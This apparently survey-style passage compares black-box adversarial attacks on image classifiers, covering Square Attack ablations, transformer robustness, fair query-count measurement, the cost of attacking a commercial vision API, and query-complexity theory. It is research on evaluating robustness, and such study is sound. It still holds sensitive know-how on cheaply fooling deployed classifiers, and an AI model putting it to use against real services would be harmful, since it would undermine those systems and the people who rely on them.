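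Even for that variant, the proof assumes a smooth loss and no clipping. ResNet-50 isn't smooth where one of its units switches on or off, and the margin loss isn't smooth where the highest-scoring wrong class changes. The theorem also requires steps that shrink as T grows, but the attack always changes values by 2ε, and its smallest patch is one pixel. A point where the loss is flat may not be an adversarial image either. The result makes it plausible that such a search keeps improving, but the evidence for Square Attack comes from experiments.

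### Removing one choice at a time

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, changing one or more design choices in each run. Every version of the attack succeeded on every image, so the query counts are directly comparable.

| Pixels changed | Random signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
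| Scattered | One per value | Random signs | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One in all | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random signs | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
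| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Moving from scattered pixels to squares, while keeping the signs independent, reduces the mean number of queries from 401 to 153. The filter argument can explain this reduction, so this row gives it some support. Similar gradients in neighbouring pixels can't explain it, because with independent signs the first-order effect depends only on the chosen pixels' gradients, not their positions.

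A shared sign per channel then cuts the mean from 153 to 73. On scattered pixels, it cuts the mean only from 401 to 339, as expected if the benefit comes from neighbouring pixels having similar gradients.

The evidence for squares over rectangles is weaker. The rectangles' sides were random multiples of the square's side, so their areas varied widely from step to step and matched the square's only on average. Some of the difference between 93 and 73 may come from the rectangles' poorly chosen sizes rather than their shape.

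Without stripes, the full method takes a mean of 91 queries instead of 73, and the median more than doubles. With scattered pixels, adding stripes also makes the median much lower but slightly raises the mean. Stripes seem to help the attack succeed quickly on easy images but help little on hard ones. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the full method's mean varied by only about two queries, so even the gap between vertical and horizontal stripes is probably real for this classifier.

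*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) reports that changing several squares at once raised the query count on three ImageNet classifiers and hardly lowered the failure rate on any of them.

### Learning the schedule

The hand-made schedule depends on the query budget, and researchers have disagreed about it. For the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest a default of p = 0.3, which makes the first square 18 pixels wide. Croce and Hein used p = 0.8, which makes it 29 pixels wide, when they included Square Attack in AutoAttack, their ensemble of attacks. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaced the schedule with two small neural networks that choose each square during the attack.

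The size controller takes the number of queries used so far and how often recent squares lowered the loss, and returns the side length of the next square. The colour controller samples one of the eight combinations of signs for red, green and blue, using each combination's recent success rate and giving every combination a nonzero probability.

Yatsura and colleagues trained both controllers on a single CIFAR-10 classifier, which they had themselves trained on adversarial images. They ran attacks of 1,000 queries on 1,000 images and used the classifier's gradients to adjust the controllers so that each square would improve the loss as much as possible. Once trained, the controllers need only scores, and neither takes the image as input, so they also work on other datasets.

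Like the hand-made schedules, the size controller shrinks the squares over time, but it shrinks them more slowly while large squares keep succeeding. On one classifier, the colour controller chose the all-plus and all-minus combinations about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under random choice.

With 500 queries, the controllers lowered robust accuracy on 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by an average of 4.3 percentage points more than the better of the two hand-made schedules. With 5,000 queries, the difference was only 0.4 points. The table shows the accuracy of undefended ImageNet classifiers after attacks with ε = 0.05. For targeted attacks, this includes every correctly labelled image that the attack failed to move to the chosen class. Both classifiers began at about 77% accuracy.

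| Classifier and goal | Hand-made, 500 queries | Learned, 500 queries | Hand-made, 5,000 queries | Learned, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inception v3, untargeted | 16.6% | 10.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 76.9% | 67.1% | 34.4% | 12.1% |
| Inception v3, targeted | 77.5% | 74.4% | 59.8% | 49.5% |

The gains look most impressive for targeted attacks, but the hand-made schedule used p = 0.01, which Andriushchenko and colleagues chose for a budget of 100,000 queries. A larger first square might have done better within 5,000 queries.

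With few queries, nearly all the benefit comes from the size controller. On one defended CIFAR-10 classifier, robust accuracy after 500 queries was 80.0% with the better hand-made schedule and 76.9% with the size controller. Adding the colour controller made no difference. At 5,000 queries, the size controller no longer helped, but the colour controller lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

### Vision transformers

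A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 × 16 pixels, converts each into a list of numbers, and then combines information across patches. Converting the patches to numbers resembles applying a filter once to each patch, without overlap. A square 50 pixels wide covers between four and nine complete patches, depending on where it lands. A square 18 pixels wide usually covers none, and from iteration 1,000 the squares are too small to cover any. If complete coverage mattered as much as the filter argument suggests, the attack should become much weaker as the squares shrink.

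Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found little difference between transformers and ResNets under Square Attack. With ε = 0.03, the attack failed on 0.9% and 1.2% of images for two undefended transformers, and on 0.0% and 0.7% for two ResNets. On 1,000 images, the gap between 0.7% and 1.2% is five images, which could easily be chance.

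The absolute rates are harder to accept. Gu and colleagues list a maximum of 100 iterations, but in tests by Yatsura and colleagues under a looser bound, the attack still failed after 500 queries on about 11% of the images that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. The listed settings may be incomplete, so the comparison between architectures is more informative than the rates.

Other tests do find transformers harder to attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), the bandit attack needed more queries and succeeded less often on transformers than on convolutional networks. The same was true of MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches but has no attention mechanism. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared many attacks by dividing the mean number of queries by the success rate. For most attacks, the transformer ViT-B/16 and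 ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, were both harder to attack than ResNet-50 or VGG-19. The extra difficulty therefore isn't specific to transformers. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to smoother, less fragmented boundaries between classes.

In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) found that images Square Attack made to fool transformers often fooled convolutional networks too, while the reverse was much less common. They suggest that the squares mainly disturb local features, on which transformers depend less. Another possibility is that the attack runs longer on a classifier that is harder to fool and leaves a stronger perturbation.

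These papers show that Square Attack works on transformers. None of them repeats the ResNet-50 ablation on a transformer, so they don't show whether squares still outperform scattered pixels there.

### Opaque strokes instead of faint squares

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) searches over thin, rotated rectangles painted on the image in solid colours. It uses a different limit, nominally restricting the area covered to 1% or 2% of the image but letting each pixel change by any amount. The result looks like a few scratches and is plainly visible.

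The attack first adds strokes, trying 25 candidates at a time and keeping the one that most lowers the original class's score. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, it removes one, tries 25 replacements, and accepts those that improve the score. The attack switches from adding strokes to replacing them based on the average coverage over a batch of images, so a single image can exceed the nominal limit.

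With a 2% setting and 10,000 queries, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of 500 images for ResNet-50, 100% for VGG-16 and 95.2% for ViT-B/16. The mean query counts were 796, 176 and 1,131, counting each failure as 10,000. These figures aren't comparable with Square Attack's because the two attacks change images in different ways. The strokes for untargeted attacks are 24 pixels long and one or two wide, too narrow to contain a 3 × 3 filter window. A rectangle evidently doesn't need to cover a whole filter window to be effective when pixels may change without limit.

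## How many queries the attacks need, compared on equal terms

Published query counts for the same attack can differ between papers. For the bandit attack on Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, four papers report means of 887, 957, 1,010 and 1,117 queries, with failure rates from 3.4% to 7%. The papers used different images, code and settings. A 20% gap between two attacks is therefore little evidence that one needs fewer queries if the two figures come from different papers.

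### One set-up for all the attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with the main competing attacks on three ImageNet classifiers. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and bounded perturbations at 0.05 in ℓ∞ norm and 5 in ℓ2 norm. Each cell gives the untargeted attack's failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries when it succeeded.

| Norm | Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
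|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Bandit | 3.4%; 957; 218 | 1.4%; 727; 136 | 2.0%; 394; 36 |
| ℓ∞ | Parsimonious | 1.5%; 722; 237 | – | – |
| ℓ∞ | CMA-ES, continuous (50 tiles) | 0.8%; 630; 259 | 0.0%; 270; 143 | 0.1%; 219; 107 |
| ℓ∞ | Diagonal CMA-ES, corners (30 tiles) | 2.3%; 424; 20 | 1.2%; 417; 20 | 0.5%; 211; 2 |
| ℓ∞ | SignHunter | 1.0%; 471; 95 | 0.1%; 129; 39 | 0.3%; 95; 43 |
| ℓ∞ | Square Attack | 0.3%; 197; 24 | 0.0%; 73; 11 | 0.0%; 31; 1 |
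| ℓ2 | Bandit | 9.8%; 1,486; 660 | 6.8%; 939; 392 | 10.2%; 511; 196 |
| ℓ2 | SimBA, cosines | 35.5%; 651; 564 | 12.7%; 582; 467 | 7.9%; 452; 360 |
| ℓ2 | Square Attack | 7.1%; 1,100; 385 | 0.7%; 616; 170 | 0.8%; 377; 109 |

The figures for the Parsimonious and CMA-ES attacks come from the papers that introduced them, so even this table is not perfectly uniform. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the other attacks themselves on 1,000 images, mostly with the settings each attack's inventors suggest.

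Under ℓ∞, Square Attack's mean query count and failure rate are the lowest or tied for lowest on all three classifiers. SignHunter, which comes closest in queries on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, needs 1.8 times as many on average on ResNet-50 and 3.1 times as many on VGG-16. The failure rates are too close together to rank the best attacks. Inception v3 labels about 77% of ImageNet images correctly, so 1,000 images leave roughly 770 to attack, and failure rates of 0.3% and 1.0% amount to about two and eight images.

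The bandit figures are better than those in the original paper, partly because a bug in the published code has been fixed. The code selected the images to attack without first standardizing their pixel values, although the classifiers had been trained on standardized images. With the bug fixed, the ℓ∞ failure rate on VGG-16 was 2.0% instead of 8.4%, and the ℓ2 rate was 10.2% instead of 17.2%. The bug probably explains much of the attack's weak performance on VGG-16, which had suggested that settings tuned on Inception v3 don't carry over.

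### Why averages over successes mislead

On Inception v3 under ℓ2, SimBA uses a mean of 651 queries and fails on 35.5% of the images, while Square Attack uses a mean of 1,100 and fails on only 7.1%. Square Attack's mean includes many hard images that SimBA's leaves out, so we can't conclude from these means that SimBA needs fewer queries on the same images.

Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore recalculated the means on the images where Square Attack, SimBA and the bandit attack all succeed. Square Attack's mean fell to 352 queries, while SimBA's hardly changed, at 647, so nearly all of SimBA's successes are probably among the shared images. If so, Square Attack averaged about 2,800 queries on the further 28% of images it solved, and those images account for most of its overall mean.

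Shared images make a fair comparison of speed, but they leave out exactly the images that separate the attacks. Counting every failure as 10,000 queries keeps them in. Another way is to divide all the queries spent, including those on failures, by the number of adversarial images obtained. For a failure rate f, a budget B and a mean m over successes, this gives

queries per adversarial image = m + B · f/(1 − f).

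| Measure (Inception v3, ℓ2) | Bandit | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 1,486 | 651 | 1,100 |
| Mean over successes, divided by success rate | 1,647 | 1,009 | 1,184 |
| Mean with each failure counted as 10,000 | 2,320 | 3,970 | 1,732 |
| Queries per adversarial image | 2,572 | 6,155 | 1,864 |

The second row uses the ratio that Zheng and colleagues use to compare how hard different classifiers are to attack. The ratio doesn't correct for failures strongly enough to rank attacks, since SimBA still comes out ahead.

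Lord and colleagues report no means, because a few images that need very many queries can dominate them. Medians avoid that problem, but a median over successes ignores failures. SimBA's median of 564 means that it had fooled Inception v3 on about 32% of all attacked images by its 564th query, while Square Attack had done so on about 46% by its 385th. A median also doesn't show how many queries the slowest successes took. Under ℓ∞ on Inception v3, the corner version of CMA-ES has a median of 20, compared with 24 for Square Attack, but more than twice the mean. A curve showing the share of all images fooled within each number of queries avoids these problems, and both papers include such curves.

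### Goal, bound, norm and classifier

Requiring a specific target class changes the query count more than switching between the better attacks does. On Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, Square Attack's mean rises from 197 queries untargeted to 4,584 targeted, and its median rises from 24 to 2,859. The targeted test allowed 100,000 queries, and more than a few of its successes would have been failures under the usual limit of 10,000.

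Square Attack still needed the fewest queries in that test. The continuous CMA-ES attack was next with a mean of 6,662, followed by the Parsimonious attack with 7,184, SignHunter with 8,814 and the bandit attack with 25,341. In targeted ℓ2 attacks with 60,000 queries, however, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of images, while SimBA failed on 25.5% and the bandit attack on 24.5%. This test used only 200 images, so the gap is uncertain, but Square Attack may not be best for every goal and norm.

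A tighter perturbation bound also raises the number of queries needed. When Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced ε from 0.05 to 4/255, a little under a third as large, Square Attack's mean query count rose from 197 to 1,013 on Inception v3 and from 31 to 424 on VGG-16. The failure rate on Inception v3 rose from 0.3% to 5.4%.

The ℓ2 attacks in the main table need more queries than the ℓ∞ attacks largely because their bound is stricter. On Inception v3, the ℓ∞ bound allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to about 26, while the ℓ2 bound allows only 5. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, the best ℓ∞ perturbation lowers a linear loss about four times as much as the best ℓ2 perturbation.

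For the same reason, the very low query counts for surrogate-guided attacks don't belong in the main table. Lord and colleagues used an ℓ2 bound of 16.4 on Inception v3, more than three times the bound used for Square Attack. GFCS therefore had a larger bound as well as a surrogate when it reached a median of 18 queries on that classifier, compared with Square Attack's 385.

The number of queries depends about as much on the classifier as on the attack. Under the ℓ∞ constraint, Square Attack needs on average more than six times as many queries on Inception v3 as on VGG-16, and SignHunter needs fewer on VGG-16 than Square Attack does on Inception v3. The number varies even more from image to image. Zheng and colleagues ran many attacks on ResNet-50 and found some images on which all of them failed or needed a great many queries. In two-dimensional slices through image space, these images lay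 far from any boundary with another class.

The results are stable for a large enough sample, though. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks on five sets of 1,000 images, with one image per class in each set. The average query counts and success rates changed little between sets, and the attacks' ranking stayed the same. This doesn't show that results from 50 or 100 images are also stable.

### Settings that decide the winner

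SimBA's poor ℓ2 result is partly due to its step size. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the default of 0.2, at which the perturbation reaches the length limit of 5 after about 900 queries. Any adversarial example SimBA finds later is too long to count, so most of the 10,000 queries were useless and its success curve goes flat.

An attacker who knows the bound can choose a step size that spreads the steps over the whole query budget. At 1.45 queries per direction, 10,000 queries test about 6,900 directions, so the step should be about 5/√6,900 ≈ 0.06. To first order, this lowers the score 3.3 times as much as steps of 0.2 within the same total length. For 60,000 queries, the same calculation gives 0.025, close to the 0.03 that Andriushchenko and colleagues found by grid search for their targeted test, where SimBA with a tuned step failed less often than Square Attack. Retesting the untargeted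 attack with a step of 0.06 would probably narrow the gap, but SimBA would also need more queries on easy images.

The clearest example of tuning affecting query counts is the comparison between P-RGF and ODS-RGF, two attacks that use a surrogate to estimate the target's gradient. ODS-RGF, which uses output-diversified directions, had appeared to need far fewer queries. Lord and colleagues reran P-RGF with ODS-RGF's default settings, a step length of 0.5 and ten directions per estimate. The table gives median queries for untargeted ℓ2 attacks with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

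| Attack and settings | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, its own defaults | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF, ODS-RGF's defaults | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |

Changing P-RGF's settings alone produces about 95% of ODS-RGF's apparent gain on VGG-16 and Inception v3. On ResNet-50, the retuned P-RGF needs half as many queries as ODS-RGF. The retuned P-RGF succeeds at least 99% of the time on all three classifiers, though ODS-RGF fails slightly less often. P-RGF usually uses 50 directions per estimate, which takes many queries for an attack that needs only a step or two.

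A version of SimBA that also uses output-diversified directions changed even more when Lord and colleagues lengthened its step to 2. The median query count fell from 117 to 15 on VGG-16 and from 275 to 36 on Inception v3, and the success rate rose on both. Differences of this size between published attacks could come entirely from settings that nobody tuned for the test. These experiments cover only untargeted ℓ2 attacks, so they don't show how much tuning contributed to ODS-RGF's large lead over P-RGF in targeted attacks.

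### What each attacker may use

Suya and colleagues raise a different objection to the case for ODS-RGF, which is that its inventors gave it four surrogate models but compared it with a Square Attack that had none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way they could. Their hybrid first builds an adversarial image on the surrogates and tries it on the target, and runs Square Attack only if that image fails.

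| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogate | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

If the images that didn't transfer took the usual 2,317 queries each, about 95% must have transferred at the first attempt. So the surrogates helped in this test mainly by making most of the search unnecessary. A new surrogate-guided attack should have to beat this hybrid, not just Square Attack alone.

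In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues also found that surrogates save the most queries. They implemented 29 query-based attacks, both score-based and label-only, in one code base and tested them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. The best score-based attack was MCG, which uses surrogates and what it has learned from attacking other images, followed closely by P-RGF. Surrogate-guided attacks also kept high success rates under small perturbation bounds. Square Attack did best among attacks that only search at random, and SignHunter did best among those that Zheng and colleagues class as gradient estimation.

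They date the improvement due to surrogates to 2022, but Subspace Attack, which they place in the same group, appeared in 2019. They also ran most attacks under both norms, including attacks designed for only one, so an attack may rank low because the norm didn't suit it.

### Newer classifiers

Square Attack remains a common choice for testing defences. In February 2026, Fu and colleagues used only this attack, reporting that the bandit attack and SignHunter were too weak in initial tests to give meaningful results. They cite BlackboxBench as ranking Square Attack first, but it ranks first only among attacks that don't use a surrogate.

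Their results on undefended classifiers update the ℓ∞ comparison. With ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries, a quarter of the usual limit, Square Attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 1.6% on WideResNet-50, 3.1% on RegNet-Y and 15.1% on MaxViT-T. MaxViT-T, which combines convolutions with a transformer's attention, is clearly harder to attack, but it still misclassified about 85% of the images.

Fu and colleagues also tried versions of Square Attack that sometimes accept an image that is worse for the attack, which helps against certain defences. On the undefended WideResNet-50, one such version left the classifier with 58.1% accuracy, compared with 1.6% under the standard attack. An attack tuned for a defended classifier can therefore make an undefended one look more robust than it is.

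Changing the image in a different way can reverse the ranking of the attacks. In November 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues searched a diffusion model's latents with 720 queries per image. The average accuracy of eleven classifiers fell to 12.6% under natural evolution strategies, 14.3% under SignHunter, 16.7% under the bandit attack and 24.1% under Square Attack. The usual arguments for squares concern neighbouring pixels and the filters applied to them, so there was little reason to expect Square Attack to have the same advantage in a latent space.

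In that test, transformers were not consistently harder to fool than convolutional networks. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 19.8% on the transformer ViT-B and to 24.0% on the convolutional ResNet-50. The two most resistant classifiers were Swin-B, a transformer that kept 43.3% accuracy, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that kept 41.4%.

Four adversarially trained classifiers did not appear to be better protected than ordinary ones. An attack using one-sided differences lowered their average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6% with 720 queries, compared with a final accuracy of 12.1% for the eleven ordinary classifiers. Adversarial training usually prepares a classifier for small changes in pixel values, but this attack can alter whole textures. The result is therefore consistent with the much lower success rates of attacks that are limited to small pixel changes, such as the Parsimonious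 attack's 48% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

### What the queries would cost

The following prices per adversarial image are calculated from the Inception v3 figures, at the $1.50 per thousand images that Guo and colleagues quoted for Google's service in 2019. They include the cost of queries used in failed attacks. Targeted attacks were limited to 100,000 queries and untargeted attacks to 10,000.

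| Attack | Untargeted, ℓ∞ | Untargeted, ℓ2 | Targeted, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | $1.96 | $3.86 | $50.17 |
| SignHunter | $0.86 | – | $14.89 |
| SimBA, cosines | – | $9.23 | – |
| Square Attack | $0.34 | $2.80 | $6.88 |

In 2019, Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with only one other attack on Google's service, because some label-only attacks might have cost up to $150 per image. At the same price per query, making a thousand untargeted adversarial images with Square Attack under the ℓ∞ bound would cost about $340.

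An attacker who can choose among many pictures pays less per adversarial image by giving up early on each picture. If Square Attack stops after 385 queries, it succeeds on about 46% of images under the ℓ2 bound. Each adversarial image then takes at most 385/0.46 ≈ 830 queries on average, or $1.25 instead of $2.80. Stopping SimBA as soon as its perturbation reaches the bound would save even more, reducing the queries per adversarial image from 6,155 to about 1,150, or $1.72. An attacker who needs one particular picture misclassified can't save money this way, and the failure rate matters more to them than the average price.

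These prices are for a classifier that returns every score unrounded. Among these papers, only SimBA's includes a sizeable test on the commercial service. The attack succeeded on about 70% of 50 images, with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. That is at most 250,000 queries for about 35 successes, or at most about $10.71 per success.

Query counts also leave out the attacker's own computing. Suya and colleagues recommend reporting local running time alongside query counts, because the ranking of attacks can depend on which of the two is limited. Their clearest example is a comparison of transfer attacks, which make no queries while they run. One method did slightly better than another after the same number of steps, but the other ran almost twice as fast and did better when both had the same amount of time.

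A surrogate can be the largest expense if the attacker has neither a suitable public model nor data to train one. Suya and colleagues cite a method that copies a CIFAR-10 classifier using at least four million queries. At the 2019 price, those queries would cost $6,000 before the first attack. The same amount would pay for about 2,100 adversarial images with Square Attack under the ℓ2 bound.

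## How query counts grow with image size in theory

The standard bounds on query counts in optimization theory grow in proportion to d, the number of pixel values in the image. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 pixel values, yet Square Attack fools the model with a mean of 197 queries under the usual ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation. The attack can use far fewer than d queries because the bounds apply to a harder task than changing one label.

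### Where the factor of d comes from

Suppose an attacker moves from x to x − ηĝ, where ĝ is a random direction u times the exact slope along u. Let g be the true gradient and K the limit on how fast it can change. The new loss is at most

L(x) − η(g · ĝ) + (K/2)η²‖ĝ‖².

The middle term is the gain, and the last is the most that curvature can subtract from it. Since ĝ equals g on average, the average gain is η‖g‖², the same as for an exact gradient step. But the average squared length of ĝ is (d + 2)‖g‖², which makes the curvature term d + 2 times as large, so the attacker must shrink η by the same factor. The best guaranteed decrease then falls from ‖g‖²/2K to ‖g‖²/(2K(d + 2)).

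If the exact gradient needs 20 steps to reach some guarantee, one random direction per step needs about 5.4 million, or 10.7 million queries.

Nesterov proves a bound of this kind for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate local minima. If R is the distance from the starting point to the minimum and h is the finite-difference step, the average excess loss after N steps is at most

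4(d + 4)KR²/(N + 1) + (9/25)h²(d + 4)²K.

The second term comes from smoothing and vanishes as h shrinks, so reaching an excess loss of τ takes on the order of dKR²/τ steps. The factor of d also appeared in a test on a quadratic function, where Nesterov's random method took about 4d times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. The factor of 4 matches his conservative step size.

A network's loss isn't convex. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, drop that assumption, but guarantee only a small gradient, not a low loss. With suitable settings, the average squared gradient length after N steps is at most

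24(d + 4)KΔ/N + 8σ√(2(d + 4)KΔ/N),

where Δ is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. They allow the loss to change randomly from one pair of queries to the next, and σ measures how much its gradient varies. An undefended classifier always returns the same scores for the same image, so σ is zero and only the first term remains.

More elaborate methods aren't known to avoid the factor of d in the worst case. Trust-region methods, for example, fit a simple model to past values and minimize it near the current point. *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (Chaudhry, 2025) shows only that they can match the worst-case guarantees of other known methods.

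### Lower bounds

These results show how many queries are enough for a particular method. A lower bound is a number of queries that every method must meet or exceed on some function in a given class.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, study a loss that is the average of many random losses. Each round draws a new random loss and reveals its value at two points of the method's choice. The hard cases are linear. Let R be the radius of the allowed ℓ2 ball and G the limit on the root mean square length of the gradients. After k rounds, with k at least d, any method still has an average error of at least

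(GR/24) · √(d/k)

on some problem in the class. A random-direction method matches this up to a constant. With m values per round instead of two, the error is proportional to √(d/(mk)), so only the total number of values matters.

The difficulty here comes from the randomness. If the linear loss were fixed, d + 1 queries would reveal its gradient exactly.

In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) instead add independent random noise with variance σ² to every value. Their losses are smooth and strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. For large enough T, the average error after T queries is at least c√(dσ²/T), where c does not depend on d or T.

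The proof uses bowl-shaped functions whose lowest points lie at corners of a small d-dimensional cube. One can choose at least 2^(d/8) corners, any two of which differ in many coordinates. Telling the corresponding functions apart takes about d/8 bits of information, and each noisy query provides very little.

They also consider methods that can only compare two points to find which has the lower value. With normally distributed errors, these methods can reduce the error at the same rate in T, although the guarantee for their own algorithm is worse by a factor of d. SimBA and Square Attack use scores mainly for such comparisons, so they may lose little by ignoring the size of a difference.

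In the table, τ is the allowed excess loss, except in the two rows for smooth losses that need not be convex, where it is the allowed squared gradient length. The counts omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Losses | Feedback | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | Smooth, convex | Exact values | d/τ are enough |
| Ghadimi and Lan | Smooth | Both queries in a pair see the same random loss | d/τ² are enough |
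| Duchi and colleagues | Convex | Both queries in a pair see the same random loss | d/τ² are enough and necessary |
| Duchi and colleagues | Convex | A new random loss at every query | At least d²/τ² |
| Jamieson and colleagues | Smooth, strongly convex | Independent error in every value | At least dσ²/τ² |
| Hikima and Takeda | Smooth | Independent error in every value | d²/τ³ are enough |

These lower bounds don't set a minimum number of queries for attacking a particular network. They show that for every method, some function requires many queries, but nobody has shown that a trained classifier is such a function. The proofs also depend on random errors in the query results, which an undefended classifier lacks. Finally, the proofs assume the attacker knows only what the class of functions implies about the gradient, but an attacker with a good surrogate already knows more.

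### When every score is noisy

The last row is closest to a defence that adds fresh noise to each score. Hikima and Takeda (2025) show how the choice of directions affects the guarantee. If an attacker measures one pixel value at a time and repeats each query b times, the average squared error of the gradient estimate is at most

3σ²d/(2h²b) + 3K²dh²/4.

At the best h, the error is proportional to σKd/√b, so reducing it to τ takes about d²/τ² repeats. Multiplying this number by 2d queries per estimate and 1/τ steps gives a total on the order of d³/τ³ queries.

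Averaging over many random directions lowers this figure to d²/τ³. For the same number of queries, the noise affects both methods about equally. The difference comes from curvature, which in the worst case adds a separate error to each of the d slopes and so forces the coordinate method to use a smaller h. Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the coordinate method is slower.

Javeri and colleagues use a similar bound to argue for their defence, which alters the scores without adding noise. Their bound on the attacker's average squared gradient is proportional to √(d³/T) after T steps, plus a term that the defence can increase. For Inception v3, d³ is about 1.9 × 10¹⁶, so the bound is far too loose to predict real query counts. The analysis also counts a small gradient as success for the attacker, whatever label the classifier outputs. The most important problem is that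 a looser upper bound doesn't prove that the attack is slower, so the case for the defence has to rest on experiments.

### Why an attack can need so few queries

An attack only has to cross the boundary where the label changes. On a linear loss with gradient g, the distance to that boundary is r = margin/‖g‖. Moving by the full ℓ2 bound ε along an estimated gradient lowers the margin by ε‖g‖ times the cosine between the estimate and g, so the label changes once that cosine exceeds r/ε.

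With q random directions, the cosine is about √(q/d) in the full space, and √(sq/m) in a space of m dimensions that contains a share s of the gradient's squared length. Call D = m/s the effective dimension. The number of directions needed is then

q ≈ D · (r/ε)²,

provided that r/ε is less than √s. Otherwise no perturbation in the smaller space is enough.

Suppose the gradient's length is 0.6. A margin of 0.30 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.5.

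| Margin | ℓ2 bound | Space searched | Effective dimension | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | All 268,203 values | 268,203 | 2,682 |
| 0.15 | 5 | All 268,203 values | 268,203 | 671 |
| 0.30 | 10 | All 268,203 values | 268,203 | 671 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 3,072 dimensions with 10% of the gradient | 30,720 | 307 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 3,072 dimensions with 10% of the gradient | 30,720 | 19 |

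With one-sided differences, these are also roughly the query counts, which drop from thousands to tens without any change to the estimator.

Real distances to the boundary are short enough for this to matter. In the ZOO paper, the white-box attack fooled Inception v3 with a mean perturbation length of 0.373. For that distance and an ℓ2 bound of 5, the formula gives about 1,490 directions in the full space. Under the same bound, the bandit attack's successful runs took a mean of 1,486 queries. The formula gets the order of magnitude right, but the close match is partly luck, since the bandit attack also uses priors and failed on about 10% of images.

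Under an ℓ∞ bound, d can drop out altogether. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, an estimated sign step lowers the margin by about 0.8ε√d‖g‖ times the cosine. Substituting √(q/d) for the cosine cancels d and leaves

q ≈ 1.6 · (r/ε)².

A larger image has more directions to search, but the same ℓ∞ bound also allows a longer perturbation, and the two effects offset each other. For r = 0.373 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 90 directions, or 180 queries in antithetic pairs. The evolution-strategies attack took a mean of 1,735 queries, so the linear estimate is much too low, probably because the loss is not linear over such a large region.

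The distance r may depend on image size. Suppose someone enlarges every pixel to a 2 × 2 block, and the classifier averages each block back to one pixel. Each original slope is now split among four pixels, which halves the gradient's length and doubles r. A search of single pixels needs four times as many directions as before, while a search that changes whole blocks needs no more than before. Query counts can therefore grow in proportion to d or not at all, depending on how much new detail the classifier uses and whether the attacker searches a suitable space. Ilyas and colleagues found a rise between these two cases, with ImageNet needing five times as many queries as CIFAR-10 for 87 times as many values.

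### A theorem about attacks themselves

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) study how many queries an attack needs, rather than how many it takes to minimize a loss. They consider two-class problems in which the attacker sees only labels.

A learning algorithm trains a classifier f on random examples. The adversarial risk is the share of all examples that a perturbation of length at most ε could make f misclassify. An attacker asks up to q yes-or-no questions about f's labels, each of which can depend on earlier answers, then fixes a rule that moves any example by at most ε. The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker can reach at least half the adversarial risk for 99% of training sets.

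This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of examples, their true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. An attacker who also knew the training set could retrain a deterministic classifier and attack it without any queries.

Let P be the highest probability, over random training sets, that any single rule p reaches half the adversarial risk. If the attacker may fail with probability κ, the main theorem gives

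query complexity ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

The proof is a counting argument. There are at most 2^q sequences of answers to q yes-or-no questions, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Each rule works with probability at most P, so the probability that at least one works is at most 2^q · P. This bound must be at least 1 − κ.

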